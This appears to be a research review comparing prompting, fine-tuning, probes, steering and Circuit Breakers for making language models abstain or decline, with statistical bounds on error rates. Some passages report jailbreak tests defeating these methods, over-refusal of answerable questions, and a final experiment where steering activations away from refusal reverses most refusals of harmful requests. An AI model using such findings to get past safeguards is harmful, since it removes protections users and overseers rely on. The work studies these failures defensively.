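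These are averages over four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, answering without retrieved documents:

| Method | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, abstentions scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% |

TruthRL removes more than half of the wrong answers and loses only about one point of correct answers, even though its training questions came from one of the four datasets. Any method that uses activations for short factual questions should have to beat this result.

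The reward also sets how sure the model should be before it answers, as the penalty for errors does in the scheme of Kalai and colleagues. If abstaining earns *a* points, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above (1 + *a*)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
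|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model moved in the intended direction each time. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they measure success as right answers minus wrong ones, which also scores an abstention as 0. For a developer who valued an abstention at half a point, the model in the last row would score 51.6 and the one in the middle row 49.2.

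They also tried using labels in training to identify questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled it unknown if all of them were wrong. They call this "knowledge boundary probing", but it doesn't involve activations. Giving a full point for abstaining on the unknown questions lowered the CRAG score from 37.2 to 32.7. They suspect that the labels went out of date during training, as Zhu and colleagues found with right-or-wrong labels. A probe that labels questions only once could have the same problem.

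Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, designed a reward for flawed questions, where the model should also explain what is wrong. One example asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,600 worked examples, then used reinforcement learning on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

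| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation or none | −1 | 0.3 |

A second small model checks whether the explanation matches a reference. Liang and colleagues report that the trained model roughly matches much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions and still does well on answerable ones.

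This reward works better for flawed questions than for missing knowledge. If a maths problem has an answer but the model can't find it, the model loses a point for admitting ignorance but nothing for guessing. TruthRL's reward does the reverse. A developer who wants the model to abstain for both reasons can't simply adopt the *Abstain-R1* table, and would have to decide what "I don't know" should earn on a question the model could not have answered.

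For harmful requests, COCA also uses words instead of activations. It has the model name the harmful concept in a request, because its developers found interventions on activations unfaithful. A person can read and dispute a named concept more easily than a vector. But a written explanation may not match the computation behind the response either, so it makes the decision easier to inspect without proving what caused it.

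## Which approach works better in direct comparisons?

Few experiments have tested a prompt, ordinary fine-tuning and an activation-based method on the same requests. In the broadest one, a study of scoping, the prompt did badly. In another, models had to avoid a single subject, and the best prompt made them abstain on it more often than any other method did.

### Permitting only some tasks

Yunis and colleagues sorted requests into ten categories, including sentiment analysis, summarisation, story writing and program execution (working out the result of a described function). In each experiment, they permitted some categories, used others as off-topic examples in training, and held out the rest to test the model on unfamiliar kinds of request. The training data usually contained 2,048 permitted and 2,048 off-topic requests. They ran the experiments on models from the Mistral, Granite and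 Llama families.

The simplest method was a two-sentence system prompt that named the permitted tasks and told the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The other methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, a probe used as a gate, Circuit Breakers (the activation loss of Zou and colleagues), and fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers. These methods all kept the system prompt, so the results show what each one adds to prompting.

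The most detailed figures are for Mistral-7B. In this experiment the model was allowed to do six kinds of classification and writing, and the off-topic examples in training were program execution and school maths:

| Method | Score on permitted tasks | Permitted requests declined | Familiar off-topic requests declined | Unfamiliar off-topic requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
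| Circuit Breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
| DPO | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Probe | – | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Yunis and colleagues then swapped the two groups, so that the model was allowed to do only program execution and school maths:

| Method | Score on permitted tasks | Permitted requests declined | Familiar off-topic requests declined | Unfamiliar off-topic requests declined |
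|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.15 | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.14 | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 0.27 | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| DPO | 0.23 | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | – | 4% | 100% | 93% |

(The score is accuracy for the classification tasks and overlap with a reference answer for the others.)

Every trained method declined at least 95% of the familiar off-topic requests, but they differed widely on unfamiliar ones. In the first experiment, the fine-tuned model declined 28% of the unfamiliar requests, while the model with only the system prompt declined 42%. The fine-tuned model had the same prompt, so training apparently weakened the prompt's effect on requests unlike the off-topic training examples.

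Circuit Breakers declined far more unfamiliar requests but left performance on permitted tasks almost unchanged. Its loss keeps the activations on permitted requests near their original values, so the model also keeps its original mistakes. In the second experiment, the prompted model already declined 16% of permitted requests, and Circuit Breakers didn't change that. Fine-tuning removed these mistakes. It also raised the score, probably in part because the model trained on reference answers and learned their format.

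The figures for unfamiliar requests are uncertain because they average only two categories, question answering and the general requests in Alpaca, and the reported spread around the 79% for Circuit Breakers is 23 points. Alpaca probably also contains requests for stories and summaries, which the model in the first experiment was allowed to write, so a perfect model might not score 100%.

Circuit Breakers' refusal rate also includes broken text. The method often makes the model repeat the same token, and Yunis and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains a string repeated four or more times. This rule seems to misclassify few answers to permitted requests, since the share of those requests counted as refused is no higher than with the prompt alone.

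The probe did about as well as Circuit Breakers on unfamiliar requests, without changing the model's weights. But the reported results cover only the probe's decisions. In a deployed system, requests that passed the probe would go to the model, which would itself decline some of them if it kept its system prompt.

Which method makes the fewest mistakes depends on what users send. This table applies the rates from the first experiment to 1,000 requests, assuming that all the off-topic ones are unfamiliar:

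| Method | Wrong decisions, 100 off-topic requests | Wrong decisions, 500 off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 148 | 340 |
| Circuit Breakers | 111 | 155 |
| Fine-tuning | 81 | 365 |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 109 | 265 |
| DPO | 55 | 235 |
| Probe | 180 | 140 |

The probe is the worst choice when most requests are permitted and the best when half are off-topic. DPO makes the fewest mistakes when most requests are permitted, but it had the lowest score on the permitted tasks, so its users would get more answers, though of slightly lower quality.

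### Why varied off-topic examples help fine-tuning

Yunis and colleagues also varied the number of off-topic categories in training while keeping the number of examples the same. With few categories, Circuit Breakers handled unfamiliar requests better than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning improved a lot as they added categories, and they conclude that fine-tuning works best when varied off-topic examples are available.

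Suppose the only permitted task is sentiment analysis and every off-topic example asks for a summary. The rules "decline requests for summaries" and "decline everything except sentiment analysis" fit this training data equally well, but only the second would make the model decline to write a recipe. If the off-topic examples also include stories, dialogues and fill-in-the-blank questions, a rule that lists what to decline gets longer, so the general rule becomes easier to learn. Nobody has shown that models learn rules like these, but this would explain why fine-tuning on two off-topic categories helped so little with unfamiliar requests.

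Circuit Breakers has to push the activations for every off-topic example away from their original values. Yunis and colleagues suggest that this is easier when the examples are alike. Training on more examples made the results less stable, perhaps because it had to move many different activations at once.

Fine-tuning and DPO changed the model's activations only near the end of the prompt, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout. Circuit Breakers had a weaker effect on the activations for unfamiliar requests, but it was still much larger than that of the other two methods. This may be why Circuit Breakers generalizes better from a narrow set of examples.

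However, neither Mistral experiment shows fine-tuning doing better on unfamiliar requests. In the second, which used off-topic examples from six categories, fine-tuning declined only 52% of unfamiliar requests, while Circuit Breakers declined 96%. Fine-tuning handled permitted tasks better in that experiment. Its refusal rate on unfamiliar requests rose from 28% in the first experiment, but the permitted tasks had also changed, so the greater variety of off-topic examples may not be the only reason.

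Variety in the off-topic training examples matters most when off-topic requests closely resemble allowed ones. In one test, the model was allowed to summarise news but not to do other kinds of summarisation. Most of the trained methods made this distinction when the off-topic examples included other kinds of summarisation. Without those examples, only the probe and the methods that used Circuit Breakers did well.

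Yunis and colleagues tested the methods on Mistral with seven kinds of adversarial prompt, all of which an attacker could use by editing only the user's message. The system prompt and plain fine-tuning held up poorly, and DPO also failed often. No method came close to stopping every attack. The probe and both versions of Circuit Breakers resisted best, but the probe also tended to refuse permitted requests.

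### Banning one subject

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, studied the reverse problem, where the model may discuss anything except one concept. Their benchmark, SELECT, contains 394 concepts in a hierarchy, taken from a database of relationships between things. A model told to avoid "rivers" should also decline questions about the Nile, but still answer questions about oceans (a sibling concept) and water bodies in general (the parent). The concepts are harmless, which reduces the influence of earlier safety training on the results.

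They tested five techniques:

- a short prompt that bans the concept
- a longer prompt with six worked examples, which also asks for written reasoning
- conditional steering modelled on CAST, the method of Lee and colleagues
- supervised fine-tuning
- supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO

The steering method used a separate vector for each banned concept, computed from 40 questions, half of them related to the concept. It combined this with a refusal vector computed from harmful and harmless requests. Fine-tuning used 1,920 examples per concept, with one refusal for every five ordinary answers.

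These are averages over the four open models in the study, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B:

| Technique | Banned concept declined | Sub-concepts declined | Siblings and ancestors answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 78% | 54% | 79% |
| Prompt with examples | 92% | 72% | 67% |
| Conditional steering | 87% | 61% | 86% |
| Fine-tuning | 87% | 79% | 69% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 63% | 46% | 85% |

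Vasisht and colleagues report that prompting and steering abstain on the banned concept 4 to 19% more often than fine-tuning does. That lead seems to depend on including the DPO version of fine-tuning, which did badly. Compared with only the supervised version on these four models, the prompt with examples is about 5 points ahead, steering is level, and the short prompt is 9 points behind.

Fine-tuning does much better than prompting or steering on sub-concepts. Across all the models tested, when the questions moved from the banned concept to its sub-concepts, abstention fell by 21 to 26 points with prompting and steering, but by 7 points with fine-tuning. In Llama 3.1, abstention with prompting and steering dropped as the sub-concepts got further from the banned concept, while abstention with fine-tuning held steady or improved.

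Fine-tuning had an advantage in this test because its data for each concept included 20 questions about sub-concepts, each with eight refusals. The steering vector used five such questions and the longer prompt used two. Vasisht and colleagues also asked the models whether each sub-concept belonged to its parent. Wrong answers could account for at most about 35% of the failures to abstain, so errors about the hierarchy explain only part of the difference.

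Fine-tuning covered sub-concepts better but made more mistakes on related subjects. Depending on the model, it wrongly declined 22–41% of questions about siblings and ancestors, compared with 9–21% for steering. Vasisht and colleagues combine siblings and ancestors, so it isn't clear how often a model meant to refuse questions about rivers also refuses questions about oceans. They claim in their introduction that prompting and steering lead to over-refusal, but in their results steering refuses too little, since it misses many sub-concepts and answers most of the related questions.

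Bans on a combination of concepts, such as "books about people", made this worse. Fine-tuned models declined 90% of the questions about narrower combinations but answered only 48% of those about neighboring or broader topics, which the ban didn't cover. Steered models declined 73% of the first group and answered 64% of the second. A developer might therefore choose steering for a narrow ban and fine-tuning when the ban has to catch every variation.

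These results also give some idea of how well CAST works, although the steering method differed from the original in several details. On individual concepts, this version declined 80–98% of questions about the banned concept, depending on the model, and 53–69% of questions about its sub-concepts.

Vasisht and colleagues also ran a small test of ten known jailbreaks on Llama 3.1, using 30 concepts, and reported the worst-case results. The model almost never abstained under attack when it relied on steering or either kind of fine-tuning. It abstained 23% of the time with the short prompt and 67% of the time with the prompt that included examples.

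### Why prompts look better in one study

The two studies seem to disagree about prompts, but they asked models to do different things:

| | Scoping study | SELECT |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Answer only the listed tasks | Answer everything except one concept |
| Correct response to an unfamiliar request | Decline | Answer, unless it falls under the concept |
| Prompt | Two sentences | Repeated instructions, with worked examples in one version |
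| Activation-based methods | Circuit Breakers and a probe | Conditional steering |
| What counts as declining | Certain words in the first 30 characters, or repeated text for Circuit Breakers | Certain phrases anywhere, unless a long answer seems to follow |

Declining too often raises a model's scores on off-topic requests in the scoping study, but lowers its score on related subjects in SELECT. In the scoping study, Mistral 7B declined 70% and 33% of familiar off-topic requests. With SELECT's short prompt, a slightly newer version of the model declined 97% of questions about the banned concept, but it answered only 49% of questions about siblings and ancestors, so much of its apparent success came from declining too often.

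Fine-tuning also seems to have opposite effects, since fine-tuned models declined too few unfamiliar requests in the scoping study and too many related questions in SELECT. Both results would make sense if a fine-tuned model declines requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse. Questions about oceans resemble questions about rivers, while a request for a recipe doesn't look much like a maths problem.

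The rules for detecting refusals could also change the ranking. SELECT's detection method agreed with human labels on 93.8% of 934 responses, but it looks for phrases such as "I cannot", so it would count most of the broken text from Circuit Breakers as answers. That could erase much of Circuit Breakers' lead. The scoping study avoids this problem for the probe by using the probe's decision directly.

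Neither study compares Circuit Breakers, an activation-based training method, with a long prompt containing worked examples. The scoping study compares it only with a basic prompt, and SELECT, which uses the better prompt, doesn't test any activation-based training.

### Models trained to admit ignorance

A good method for handling missing knowledge should make the model abstain more on questions it can't answer without making it decline questions it can answer. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested both requirements with questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could use five passages from an old copy of the game's wiki as well as what they had learned in training. The old wiki contained the answers to 700 questions. Another 300 were about things added to the wiki after 31 March 2025, such as how many armour points copper horse armour gives. The old pages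 list leather, iron, gold and diamond armour, but not copper.

A model abstains correctly here if it responds that it lacks the information. Qwen3 32B instead answered that copper horse armour wasn't a recognised item and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because an item missing from old documents may still exist.

One comparison covered three models trained to abstain and the models they were built from. Two were trained with Trust-Align, which trains models to base their answers on retrieved documents and decline when they can't. The third was Abstain-R1, whose training also rewards explaining what is wrong with a flawed question. Neither method uses activations. Training raised correct abstention in all three models, but also made them attempt fewer answerable questions.

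Trust-Align 3B abstained correctly on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original Qwen2.5-3B, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. The search found the relevant passage for 91% of the answerable questions, so missing documents explain few of the refusals to answer them.

Gemma 4 31B, which had no special training to abstain, correctly abstained on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. In this test, Trust-Align 3B would decline about 18 more unanswerable questions than Gemma, but also about 365 more answerable ones. Gemma is ten times larger, though, so this isn't a fair test of the training method.

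Thakur and colleagues also compared the trained models with 40 other configurations, each a model with its reasoning mode on or off. They plotted a line showing the highest rate of correct abstention among the other configurations that attempted at least a given share of answerable questions. The three trained models fell on or near this line. Training changed how the models balanced failing to abstain against declining answerable questions, but it did not clearly give them a better trade-off than the best of the other configurations.

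Compared with no documents, a single search raised both correct abstention and the share of answerable questions attempted in 33 of the 40 configurations. Average correct abstention rose from 17.1% to 56.4%. Letting models search up to two more times lowered that average to 46.4% and barely changed the accuracy of their answers, so more text can also make a model more likely to guess.

These results cover one game and depend partly on language models as judges, although the main judge agreed with the human majority on 96% of 70 responses. They also don't directly test methods such as GeoDe, which use a probe to choose the training examples. Those methods should still be judged by whether they increase correct abstention without losing as many answers.

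### Cost and access

The methods also differ in what a developer needs and who pays for it:

| Method | Access needed | Cost for each request | To change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text only | Extra text to process, plus any written reasoning | Edit the prompt |
| Conditional steering | Activations | Extra code inside the model | Compute a new concept vector |
| Probe as a gate | Activations | A small extra network | Retrain the probe |
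| Fine-tuning or DPO | Weights, or a provider's training service | None | Train again |
| Circuit Breakers | Weights and activations | None | Train again, and perhaps retune |

Prompts take the least effort to set up, but the model has to process them with every request. The better prompt in SELECT makes the model explain its decision before it answers, and for a simple question the explanation could take more compute than the answer. Fine-tuning takes more effort and compute up front and can damage unrelated abilities, so it makes the most sense when the rule is fixed and there are many requests.

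Yunis and colleagues found that most methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples, though DPO kept improving with more. The amount of training data may therefore not be the main obstacle, and making the off-topic requests varied probably takes more thought than collecting many of them.

The probe adds little computation. For a model the size of Mistral-7B, with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, the probe has about 34 million weights, less than 0.5% of the model's total. But it did poorly on smaller models, perhaps because their activations hold the same information in fewer numbers.

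Circuit Breakers was the hardest method to set up. The best layers to train on differed between models, and small changes in the number of training steps could change the results a lot. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless varied off-topic examples are hard to get.

### Were the prompts good enough?

Yunis and colleagues tuned the training methods far more than the prompt. They searched over seven learning rates and five training lengths, but report only one form of system prompt. Their conclusion that prompting is inadequate may be right for that prompt on those small models, but we can't infer from it how well a carefully developed prompt would work.

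The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. A prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at the highest threshold. A comparison that used only the original prompt would have badly underestimated how much prompting could increase Gemma's abstention.

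More abstention isn't always an improvement. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) compared four prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the one with negative examples increased both correct and mistaken abstentions. In *Dr. No* (2026), a prompt asking models that process images and text to abstain also made them decline answerable questions.

*Dr. No* uses a fairer design for testing whether an internal method adds anything to prompting. It gives the model the same abstention prompt with and without steering, so steering is the only difference. But it steers with sparse autoencoder features rather than training the model, so its results can't show whether activation-based training would beat a good prompt.

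Recent training studies often use older models. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. It also gives TruthRL and one other training method a prompt that allows abstention, while two others get one that asks only for an answer. These prompts may suit how each method works, but they make it harder to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

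No comparison found so far tests activation-based training against several strong prompts on a model released in 2026. GeoDe comes closest, with a six-example prompt, but its newest model is Qwen3-8B, from 2025.

Results from small models may also understate what prompting can do. In SELECT, GPT-4o with the longer prompt declined 99.7% of questions about the banned concept and 79.6% of those about its sub-concepts, while answering 94.6% of questions about sibling and ancestor concepts. None of the fine-tuned open models came close to that combination. However, GPT-4o had written the test questions, which may have helped it, and nobody fine-tuned it on the same task.

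## What is guaranteed about when a trained model declines?

Nobody can guarantee that a language model will decline a particular new question that it should decline. With enough test questions like the ones users will ask, a developer can calculate an upper limit on how often the model goes wrong on average. Because the limit comes from testing, it works the same way whether the model is made to decline by a prompt, a gate or fine-tuning.

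### Bounding the error rate

The simplest case, called selective prediction, is a system with a score and a threshold, such as a probe used as a gate. The developer fixes both, runs the system on held-out questions (ones not used to build it), and counts the errors among the questions it answers. Suppose the system answers 500 questions and gets 15 wrong. Its observed error rate is 3%, but the true rate could be higher, since another 500 questions might have produced more errors.

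Hoeffding's inequality limits how far off the estimate is likely to be. With *n* answered questions, the true error rate is at most

observed rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*)

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For *n* = 500 and *δ* = 0.05, the added margin is √(3.00/1000), or about 0.055, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 8.5%. This is a cautious figure. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives about 4.6% for the same data.

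The developer has to choose the threshold before the test. If the developer tries 20 thresholds on the same questions and keeps the one that looks best, some of its success will be luck. Dividing *δ* by 20 corrects for this and raises the Hoeffding bound from 8.5% to 10.7%, if the chosen threshold still gives 15 errors in 500 answers. The same correction applies when a developer trains 20 versions of a model and picks the best on one test set.

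The bound also covers only the errors that the grader finds. If a language model grades the answers and misses a quarter of the mistakes, 15 recorded errors mean about 20 real ones. A model can also have a low error rate while declining almost everything, so over-abstention needs a separate count and bound.

### Conformal abstention

Instead of testing one threshold, a developer can name a tolerable error rate and let the data pick the threshold. This is conformal abstention. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, scored each question by how well several sampled answers from Gemini Pro agreed with each other, but the method would accept a probe's score just as well. For *n* calibration questions and a tolerated rate *α*, their rule comes down to choosing the lowest threshold for which

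(wrong answers + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*.

With 999 calibration questions and *α* = 5%, the system may give up to 49 wrong answers on them, because the calculation counts the next question as an error in advance, and (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 5%.

The proof requires the calibration questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new question is then equally likely to take any place among the 1,000. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) gives the classic version of this symmetry argument in an appendix. The argument requires no assumptions about the model or the score. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless, but the system then declines more often, in the worst case every time.

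The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system receives 1,000 questions, answers 100 and gets 50 of those wrong, its error rate by this definition is 5%, even though half of the answers it gives are wrong.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a developer with an unlucky set may exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove a stronger version for independently drawn questions. The developer splits the calibration data into three parts, finds a threshold on each with a slightly adjusted rule, and uses the strictest. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then at most *e* × *α*, or 13.6% when *α* is 5%, which is much looser than the limit that holds on average.

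Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, aim for the figure that users care about more, the chance that an answer is correct given that the system answers. The developer first chooses what share of questions to answer. If 1 − *α* is that share, *c* of the *n* calibration answers are correct, and at least 1 − *β* of correct answers pass the threshold, they claim that the chance is at least

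(1 − *β*) / (1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*.

Suppose the model got 400 of 999 questions right, the system answers half, and 80% of the correct answers pass. The formula gives 0.8/0.501 × 0.4, or about 64%.

The formula as written is not a strict guarantee. One step of the proof treats *c*/*n* as the model's exact accuracy, when it is an estimate from a sample. If the true accuracy were 37%, the same formula would give 59%. The proof also treats *β* as fixed in advance, although it comes from the calibration data. These gaps shrink with more data, and measured correctness stayed above the claimed limit in the paper's test on one dataset.

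To score an answer, they measure how much each layer's MLP contributes to each token's activation, how much the activation changes direction from one step to the next, and how closely it aligns with typical activations for correct and incorrect answers. A separately trained classifier combines these measurements with the token's probability to produce the score. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, the score had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 across six datasets. It beat the best rival by 0.16 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but by only 0.01 on a test of common sense.

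In the main result, 75% of the answers given were correct on average. This accuracy was measured in testing and is not a guaranteed minimum. The language model needs no further training, but the score was trained on 80% of the labelled data.

### An average hides the bad cases

Suppose the system with the 3% error rate answers two kinds of question. 90% of its answers are about geography, and 1% of those are wrong. The other 10% are about medication, and 21% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 21% = 3%, so the bound holds, but a patient asking about a dose still has about a one in five chance of a wrong answer.

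If the questions later become half geography and half medication, the overall rate rises to 11%, above the 8.5% limit, even though the system has not changed. A developer can protect against the first problem by computing a separate bound for each subject, with enough questions in each. Protecting against the second requires monitoring what users ask and testing again when it changes.

It is even harder to guarantee that a model will decline harmful requests, because attackers choose their wording to get past the system. Even if the model declines all 10,000 ordinary harmful requests in a test, that result puts no upper limit on how often a new jailbreak will succeed.

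Some methods work even when future questions don't resemble past ones. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a system that keeps adjusting its abstention rule as feedback arrives, even if an adversary picks the questions. The gap between its error measure and the target shrinks in proportion to √(ln|*H*|/*T*), where |*H*| is the number of candidate rules and *T* is the number of questions so far. The gap is therefore ten times smaller after 100,000 questions than after 1,000. But the system depends on someone reporting whether its responses were right, and it learns from errors that have already reached users.

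### Training hides the threshold

Abstention fine-tuning spreads the decision to decline through the weights, so a developer has no visible threshold to inspect and no simple way to choose a 2% error rate instead of 5%. The developer can still bound the error rate by treating the finished model as a fixed rule, giving it fresh questions, and counting the errors among its answers, as with the 500 above. The same method works for a prompted model. Without that measurement, neither the training objective nor an instruction to "answer only if you are 95% sure" establishes any error rate.

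A bound measured before training doesn't carry over to the trained model, because training changes both the answers and the activations that a probe would read. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B lost most of its ability to solve science problems as fine-tuning continued, but a test against only its original labels for those problems would have shown steady improvement.

Overall rates can mislead too. Another version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on maths decisions with explanations from a stronger model, chose to attempt 82.4% of problems and could solve 81.8%. Although these rates nearly match, only 79.0% of its individual decisions to attempt or decline were right. Attempting every problem would have made 81.8% of them right.

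A developer who wants an adjustable threshold can put a gate on the trained model. The developer must first finish training, then fit the probe on the final model's activations, then choose the threshold on new questions, and finally compute the bound on questions not used in any earlier step. After any later change to the weights or the system prompt, the bound is no longer guaranteed.

### Recall and truth

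A valid bound includes confident mistakes, but a stricter threshold may not remove them. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mostly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

Researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 statements to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". "Chicago" is an associated error because the model has learned a real link between Obama and Chicago but applies it to the wrong question. An "unassociated" error depends less on the name, as when a model outputs "Portland" as the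 birthplace of someone it has learned nothing about.

They then tested how well different signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance:

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Probe, last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
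| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |

Fine-tuning had the same problem. After LLaMA was trained to decline on 1,000 questions with unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had originally answered correctly. So it was no more likely to decline when it would confidently recall the wrong thing than when it would recall the right thing. Training directly on associated errors raised abstention on them to just 33%.

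Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's mistakes overall, but they were more common for well-known subjects. Among the most popular subjects, the model completed 52% of statements correctly, made associated errors on 14% and unassociated errors on 34%. If a gate caught every unassociated error in this group and nothing else, it would pass 66 of every 100 answers, and 14 of those 66 (21%) would be wrong.

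The definition makes some of this overlap unavoidable, because an error counts as associated only if it relies on the subject as strongly as a typical correct answer does. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention-based signals, but found the same pattern in the activations at the name and the last token. Their last-token probe also used only the final layer, and a middle layer might do better. Even so, 0.69 is clearly above chance, unlike the result for answer probability. Activations seem to add some information about confidently wrong answers, but much less than their results on other errors would suggest.

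### New subjects and longer conversations

Every bound above except the online one requires future questions to resemble the test questions, so it matters how a signal behaves when they don't. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested six recent open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used two datasets for each of three problems: maths questions that lack a fact, passages that lack the answer, and questions whose answer nobody knows. They trained logistic probes on one dataset and applied them unchanged to the others.

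| Probe trained and tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same dataset (average for each model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| Two different maths datasets | 0.77–0.97 |
| Two different passage datasets | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD passages, in either direction | 0.38–0.94 |
| SelfAware's unknowable questions, then a maths dataset (SUM) | 0.46–0.57 |

The signal carries over fairly well when the reason for declining stays the same. How well it carries over between maths and passages depends heavily on the model and the layer. A score of 0.38 means the probe ranked questions worse than chance.

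The last row may have less to do with abstention than it seems. A classifier that saw only the words of each question scored 0.94 on SelfAware, so the probe may rely on differences in style that don't exist in maths questions. When the researchers removed the part of the activations that word frequencies could predict, transfer to SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They leave open whether models represent unknowable questions separately.

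Probes' thresholds transferred to new domains less well than their rankings of questions, as Lavi and colleagues also found. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on all but one domain, converted their scores to calibrated probabilities, and used a threshold of 0.5 to gate questions from the remaining domain. In the two models they analysed most closely, the gate blocked 94–99% of maths questions, half of which had answers, and none of the SQuAD questions. Yet within each dataset, the probe usually ranked questions better than chance.

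Averaged over the test questions, the gate made all four models it was tried on behave better than they did with no special instruction. A one-line prompt asking them to abstain did better still:

| Correct behaviour | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 37.8% | 37.8% | 42.7% | 31.5% |
| Gate | 58.9% | 52.5% | 60.9% | 51.5% |
| Abstain prompt | 63.6% | 61.1% | 66.3% | 58.2% |

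Conversations differ more from the single questions the probes were trained on. The researchers built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time, so the model should keep asking for more until it has enough information. In three of the four models, the probes had an AUROC of only 0.20–0.55 in the middle and late layers, which had worked best on single questions. The lowest values are well below 0.5, which means the signal had reversed. Across all four models, the probe classified the request as complete too early in 74–98% of conversations, usually by one or two turns.

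Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93. But a classifier using only the words of the user's messages reached 0.91, so the activations may add very little here.

The researchers then used these retrained probes to decide when the model should ask a question, with a simulated user who could reply. They compared this with a prompt-based method that restates all the user's messages before the final answer. These are the shares of conversations that ended in a correct result:

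| | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special treatment | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Probe decides when to ask | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| True labels decide when to ask | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Restating the messages | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

Qwen would have done worse even with a perfect detector than with no intervention. So the main weakness is how the models use the extra information, which a better bound on detection errors wouldn't fix. These probes and gates didn't change the weights, and nobody has run the same tests on a model trained with activation signals.

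### When the model reasons first

A reasoning model can change course while it writes, so a measurement of its activations at the end of the question may not settle what it will do. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses. They steered its activations away from refusal and varied what happened to its written reasoning:

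| Steering | Reasoning | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| None | Taken from the steered run | 48% |

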